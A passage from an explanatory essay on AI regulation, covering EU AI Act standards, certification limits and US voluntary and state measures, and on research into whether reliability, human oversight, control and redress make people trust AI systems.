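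The standard does not set a minimum accuracy for a model. Suppose two providers of systems that rank applicants each set a target, test against it every month and investigate any failure. One aims to find 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and the other 30 per cent. Both could run their procedures well enough to earn a certificate, even though the second provider's product misses most of the qualified applicants. The certificate may also cover only part of a company, so a customer should check that it includes the team responsible for the product.

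Certification still makes a company less likely to forget about its failures, because the company has to record them and assign someone to fix them. Many of the companies in the HFS Research survey had no such person. But a customer who wants to know whether the ranking system works needs its test results. The certificate also does not give a provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission chose EN 18286 for that purpose.

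### Voluntary and state measures in the United States

American federal policy relies more on voluntary commitments. NIST's framework is voluntary, and banks face no penalty merely for departing from the guidance on their models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on AI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it.

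The accord is broader than the AI Act in one respect, because it brings an outside auditor into companies whose general-purpose models may never appear on a list of high-risk uses. It does much less for a rejected job applicant, because it concerns how a few large developers govern themselves, while the Act will place duties on the maker of the ranking system and on the employer, whatever their size.

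Illinois has an audit law, and California has a register of AI auditors. A law can bind companies that would never have signed a voluntary accord. A register identifies auditors to customers, who have little reason to rely on a favourable audit if they don't know who carried it out. But a registered auditor may not be competent or independent, and even a good auditor needs a standard to judge the system against.

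### Flexible duties or paper compliance?

Businesses have a reasonable case for flexibility. A breast-screening programme must keep false alarms rare, while an employer may be willing to interview one unsuitable candidate for every four good ones. A single legal minimum for accuracy would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. Technology executives quoted by TechRound called for risk-based rules focused on implementation, and one argued that clear rules do not slow innovation.

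The case for delay is that companies could not prepare for requirements that had not been fully explained. The Omnibus says that late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment systems made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also mentions the difficulties of smaller companies. For similar reasons, it relaxed a separate duty on companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Companies now have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge.

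The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. The final law sets fixed dates instead, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Companies therefore know when the duties begin, but the robustness standard may not be ready by then. The project that began in August 2026 has less than 16 months until the first deadline, while EN 18286 took more than three years from the Commission's original request.

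Critics object to the vagueness and to who will resolve it. PYMNTS's *Governing AI Through Standards* (2025) summarises an argument that leaving core duties to private standards bodies lacks legitimacy, because many of those duties affect fundamental rights. Engineers can help decide how to measure the errors of a system that ranks job applicants, but setting the number of qualified people an employer may wrongly reject is partly a political decision, and rejected applicants are unlikely to sit on the committee that makes it.

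Vague duties also make it easier to comply on paper. The provider of the ranking system can choose the measure of accuracy, decide what level is appropriate and assess whether its own product meets it. Each freedom is defensible by itself, but together they would let a careless provider approve a poor product.

The critics are right about this risk, but a universal accuracy threshold would be a poor remedy. Lawmakers could instead let the provider set its own pass mark, but require it to choose and justify both the mark and the measure before testing. The provider would then have to publish its result alongside that of a simple alternative, such as random selection, so that an employer could see that the advertised 93 per cent was only seven points better than random selection. It would also have to report how many planted errors recruiters caught.

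## Do reliability and oversight make people trust AI systems?

An employer could comply with every article of the AI Act, and job applicants could still distrust the system it uses to rank them. Researchers study what people trust through questionnaires and experiments, but they use the word "trust" for several different things they measure.

### Saying, choosing and relying well

Some studies ask people whether they trust a system, and others observe whether they choose to use it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, describes cases where people's stated trust is higher or lower than their behaviour suggests. People may say they trust a system but avoid it because the risk seems high. In one cross-cultural study, a preprint, participants said they trusted AI less than people for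 moral advice, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

Neither measure shows whether people rely on a system when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. Suppose an AI system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 90. Anna accepts everything and gets 90 right. Ben accepts 85 of the 90 correct answers and three of the ten wrong ones, so he gets 92 right. If trust were measured by how often people accept the advice, Anna would score 100 per cent and Ben 88 per cent, even though Ben gets more cases right.

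People often reject correct advice from algorithms. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public did so 45.1 per cent of the time, and a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point did so 44.4 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have rejected the advice because they were confident in their first answer, rather than because they distrusted the algorithm.

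### How strongly does performance predict trust?

The results of meta-analyses, which combine many studies, have changed over time. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) describes two of them. In 2011 Hancock and colleagues found that trust in robots depended mainly on the robot, and little on the user or the setting. A later analysis of trust in AI by Kaplan and colleagues again found that performance and reliability mattered a lot, but so did the user and the setting.

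A newer analysis in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) combines 120 studies from 104 articles. Yu reports correlations, where 0 means two things are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The last column below converts each correlation into a probability, assuming both quantities follow a bell curve.

| Factor | Correlation with trust in AI | 95% confidence interval | Chance that someone above average on the factor is also above average in trust |
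|---|---|---|---|
| How able the user thinks the AI is | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 | 75% |
| User's attitude to technology | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 | 73% |
| Whether people who matter to the user think they should use AI | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 | 69% |
| How benevolent the user thinks the AI is | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.41 | 59% |
| Transparency of the AI | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 | 58% |
| Performance of the AI | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 | 58% |
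| How much integrity the user thinks the AI has | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.34 | 56% |

Better performance is associated with more trust, but much less strongly than the opinions of friends and colleagues are. Age and gender had almost no effect overall. The link between performance and trust was weaker in experiments (0.15) than in studies that only observed a correlation (0.36), perhaps because people who already like a system also rate its performance highly. The link was 0.28 when researchers measured trust as an attitude and 0.14 when they measured behaviour, although Yu's further analysis did not confirm that difference.

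A company that sells a bad product could still lose trust, even though the correlation is only 0.24. A correlation depends on how much the systems in the studies differed, and an experiment that compares 85 per cent accuracy with 90 per cent will find a weaker effect than one that compares 50 with 90. The figure of 0.70 may be too high because, as Everett and colleagues point out, questionnaires about trust often ask whether the system is reliable, so the researchers are partly correlating a belief with itself. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that a company gains trust from better performance only if people notice it.

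Trust seems to depend on consistency as well as average performance. In *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours*, people worked alongside computer agents and rated their trust in each from 1 to 11. They trusted the reliable agents more. Of two highly reliable agents, they preferred the more predictable one, but predictability made no significant difference when the agents were unreliable. This fits the earlier comparison of steady and erratic agents, since a user can plan around a steady agent's failures.

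### When people see an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that showing people a good system's record can make them less willing to rely on it. In most of their five studies, participants saw a statistical model make forecasts, made forecasts themselves, did both or did neither. They then chose whether to stake a cash bonus on the model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own.

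The model was more accurate in every study, but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This was generally true even of those who had seen it forecast more accurately than they did. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Confidence in their own forecasting was 2.70 among people who had not made forecasts and seen the results and 2.47 among those who had, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

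Participants had some reason to lose confidence, because the model was poor. The task was to predict where business students would rank among their classmates, from 0 to 100. The model missed by about 23 points on average and participants by about 27. If the students were evenly spread, someone who answered 50 every time would have missed by about 25. But most participants who had seen the model's results made the mistake of tying the bonus to their own predictions, even though they were about as confident in the model as in themselves.

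People had less reason to lose confidence in the model in another task, ranking the 50 American states by number of airline passengers. The model missed by about four places and people by about eight, yet seeing the model's results still made people less likely to choose it. But among those who had seen the model outperform them, the decline was not statistically significant in the first airline study, which had 410 participants. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the study with 1,036 participants because similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and this time the decline was significant.

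People do not always start out averse to algorithms. Participants who had seen no forecasts were more confident in the model than in the human. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions, varying what they were told about whether the source was a person or an algorithm, and found no evidence of aversion in that task. The results are compatible if people object more to errors they have seen than to algorithms themselves. If so, a company that publishes its failure rate may lose users to a human alternative whose failures nobody has counted. Publishing both rates would be fairer, though many participants who had seen both the model's and the human's forecasts still preferred the human.

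### Giving people some control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. Some had to use a model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. Others could adjust each forecast by up to ten points, and those who chose to use the model changed its forecasts by only 4.7 points on average. In a later experiment, the size of the allowed adjustment did not affect people's willingness to use the model.

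*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea again with 280 people, who predicted how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour.

| Share of people who chose the model | Test scores (original) | Bicycle rentals (replication) |
|---|---|---|
| Could not change its forecasts | 32% | 51% |
| Could adjust them within a limit | 76% | 74% |

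The effect persisted but was about half as large. Letting people adjust the model also improved their forecasts. These were off by an average of 128 bicycles when people could not adjust the model, 110 when they could adjust it a little, and 100 when they could change it freely. The model's own average error was about 80. Control helped because more people used the model when they could adjust it, but their changes reduced the benefit.

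Half the participants also saw charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day. This made little difference: 64 per cent chose the model with the charts and 60 per cent without them. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed, so the charts may have helped slightly. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust.

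### Does human review earn trust?

Human oversight reassures some people, as companies that advertise it expect. Respondents quoted in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) believed that humans should keep control and that a system could not perform as well as a person. By this reasoning, a system is more trustworthy if any human creates or evaluates its output, even if that person is bad at finding errors.

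Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested acceptance and accuracy. They asked 292 people to choose between recommendations from an algorithm and an equally accurate person. Participants preferred the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. Some had to accept the recommendation unchanged, while others could monitor and adjust it. The chance to adjust it raised the preference for the algorithm by seven percentage points.

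It also made the resulting decisions less accurate. Participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were at their worst. Human review therefore attracted users but did not protect them from bad recommendations. The bicycle experiment had a better result because many of its participants would otherwise have ignored a good model. Whether review helps depends on how well people review and on what they would do without it.

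The stakes are higher in courts and public agencies. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system, which they received either before or after making their own judgement. Incorrect support affected their judgements. A defendant reassured by having a human judge may not know that the system's mistake has influenced the judge.

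These experiments do not show whether review makes a decision seem fair to the person it affects. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the participant was the human in the loop and had control, whereas a rejected job applicant has no control and the reviewer is a stranger who works for the employer. A better test would give applicants the same rejection but tell some that software decided alone, some that a recruiter checked the decision, and some how many wrong rejections the recruiter usually catches. If applicants who were told how many errors the recruiter catches trusted the process no more than those told only that a recruiter checked, a company would have little commercial reason to make its review effective.

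### What people say in large surveys

Laboratory studies often use students or paid online volunteers, so large surveys are a useful check. For a 2025 study, the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people around the world. According to Everett and colleagues, almost half were willing to trust AI. People trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI used in human resources, and trust was higher in emerging economies such as Nigeria, India and Egypt. KPMG helped pay for the study and sells advice on AI, so it gains if companies worry about trust.

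Measured reliability probably doesn't explain the preference for healthcare AI, because few respondents can have compared error rates for diagnosis and recruitment. They may trust hospitals more than HR departments, or they may assume that someone has tested anything a doctor uses, although Epic's first sepsis model shows that this assumption can be wrong.

Anthropic's 2026 study of more than 80,000 people supports the business claim more directly, because unreliability was the concern they cited most. Anthropic drew the sample from users of its own Claude models, so the study left out people who refuse to use AI, whose objections may be quite different. Users also encounter mistakes every day but may never find out how a company has used their data, so errors come to mind more easily.

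The participants in that study were using AI despite their complaint. Unreliability may limit what they use it for, or change how much they check its output, without making them stop using it. A company could test whether better reliability would increase trust by asking users what they would delegate to AI if errors became rarer, then seeing whether they do once errors fall.

### Why a safe driverless car may not seem safe

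Driverless cars should be a favourable case for the claim that reliability earns trust. Everett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust better for automated vehicles and general algorithms than for robots and chatbots that people deal with socially. Waymo also has far better safety evidence than most AI products, with an estimated 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

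But passengers cannot detect that difference from their own rides. Someone who rides ten miles a week could expect to be in an injury crash once in about 2,900 years at Waymo's rate, compared with once in 510 years at the human rate, so both kinds of ride will seem safe. Passengers will learn about crashes from the news, which is more likely to report a driverless car hitting a child than a million uneventful miles. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* points out that faith in self-driving cars depends on perceived as well as actual performance. The algorithm experiments suggest that one visible mistake could outweigh a better record.

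Surveys and ridership figures also cover different people. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, some participants read a description of a self-driving car and then completed a questionnaire, so their answers reflect what they imagined. Waymo's passengers have chosen to ride in one. Waymo's total mileage in four of its areas grew by more than half in the first six months of 2026, which would make little commercial sense if nobody wanted to ride. This growth does not show that the wider public is willing, because enthusiasts alone could fill a small fleet.

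Even an accurate measure of people's willingness to trust AI systems could favor harmful designs. Everett and colleagues report that people trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves, and prefer cars that protect their passengers to cars that protect pedestrians. A company that designed its cars to win passengers' trust might therefore make the street more dangerous for everyone else.

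### Motives, accountability and redress

A rival explanation is that people care less about how well a system works than about who runs it, what its operators want and who bears the consequences when it fails. For example, according to Everett and colleagues, autonomous weapons could be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust their use in military strikes, largely because they consider the weapons less moral. In a preprint covering 20 AI systems, performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

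Yu found that trust was much more closely linked to perceived ability than to perceived benevolence or integrity, which seems to contradict this view. But those figures describe what people thought of the AI, and a customer may be suspicious of the company instead. A customer whose insurer's software has just rejected a claim has good reason to wonder whether the insurer is cheating them, unlike someone predicting bicycle rentals for researchers in a laboratory. Experiments in which nobody's interests conflict are therefore likely to understate the importance of motives.

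A developer's reputation can also change how much people trust a system, even when the system stays the same. *Trust in AI* (2024) explains that people may trust a system less than its capabilities warrant if its developers lack documentation or a good reputation. People may also trust a weak product too much because its developer is famous. Everett and colleagues warn that developers could misuse certification labels to win trust they have not earned.

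Trust in AI varies between countries, which suggests that it depends on more than the product. In a systematic review that Everett and colleagues cite, average trust in AI ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. They suggest that such differences might reflect people's trust in their governments to regulate AI, but caution that people in different cultures may use rating scales differently.

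Trust in the operator can also be selfish. People are less likely to see an AI system as unjust when its unfair decision benefits them. An insurer could therefore be popular with the customers its software favours, and a survey of satisfied customers would miss the people the software had wronged.

Professionals care about accountability because they may have to answer for an AI system's mistakes. *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners’ Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* distinguishes trust in a system's predictions from trust in data privacy and in legal protection if a patient is harmed. A doctor might consider a system accurate and still avoid it for fear of being sued. Better test results would not remove that fear, but a clear liability rule might. The researchers call for more work on which kind of trust matters most.

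Redress and reliability can also support each other. Suppose an insurer promises £200 to every customer whose claim its software wrongly rejects. If it handles 100,000 claims, the promise costs £200,000 when the software wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them and £1 million when it wrongly rejects 5 per cent. The promise costs less if the software is reliable, so it gives customers some evidence of reliability even if they cannot interpret test results. But an insurer with unreliable software can also make the promise cheaply if customers rarely discover that a rejection was wrong, so the promise needs an independent appeals process to be credible.
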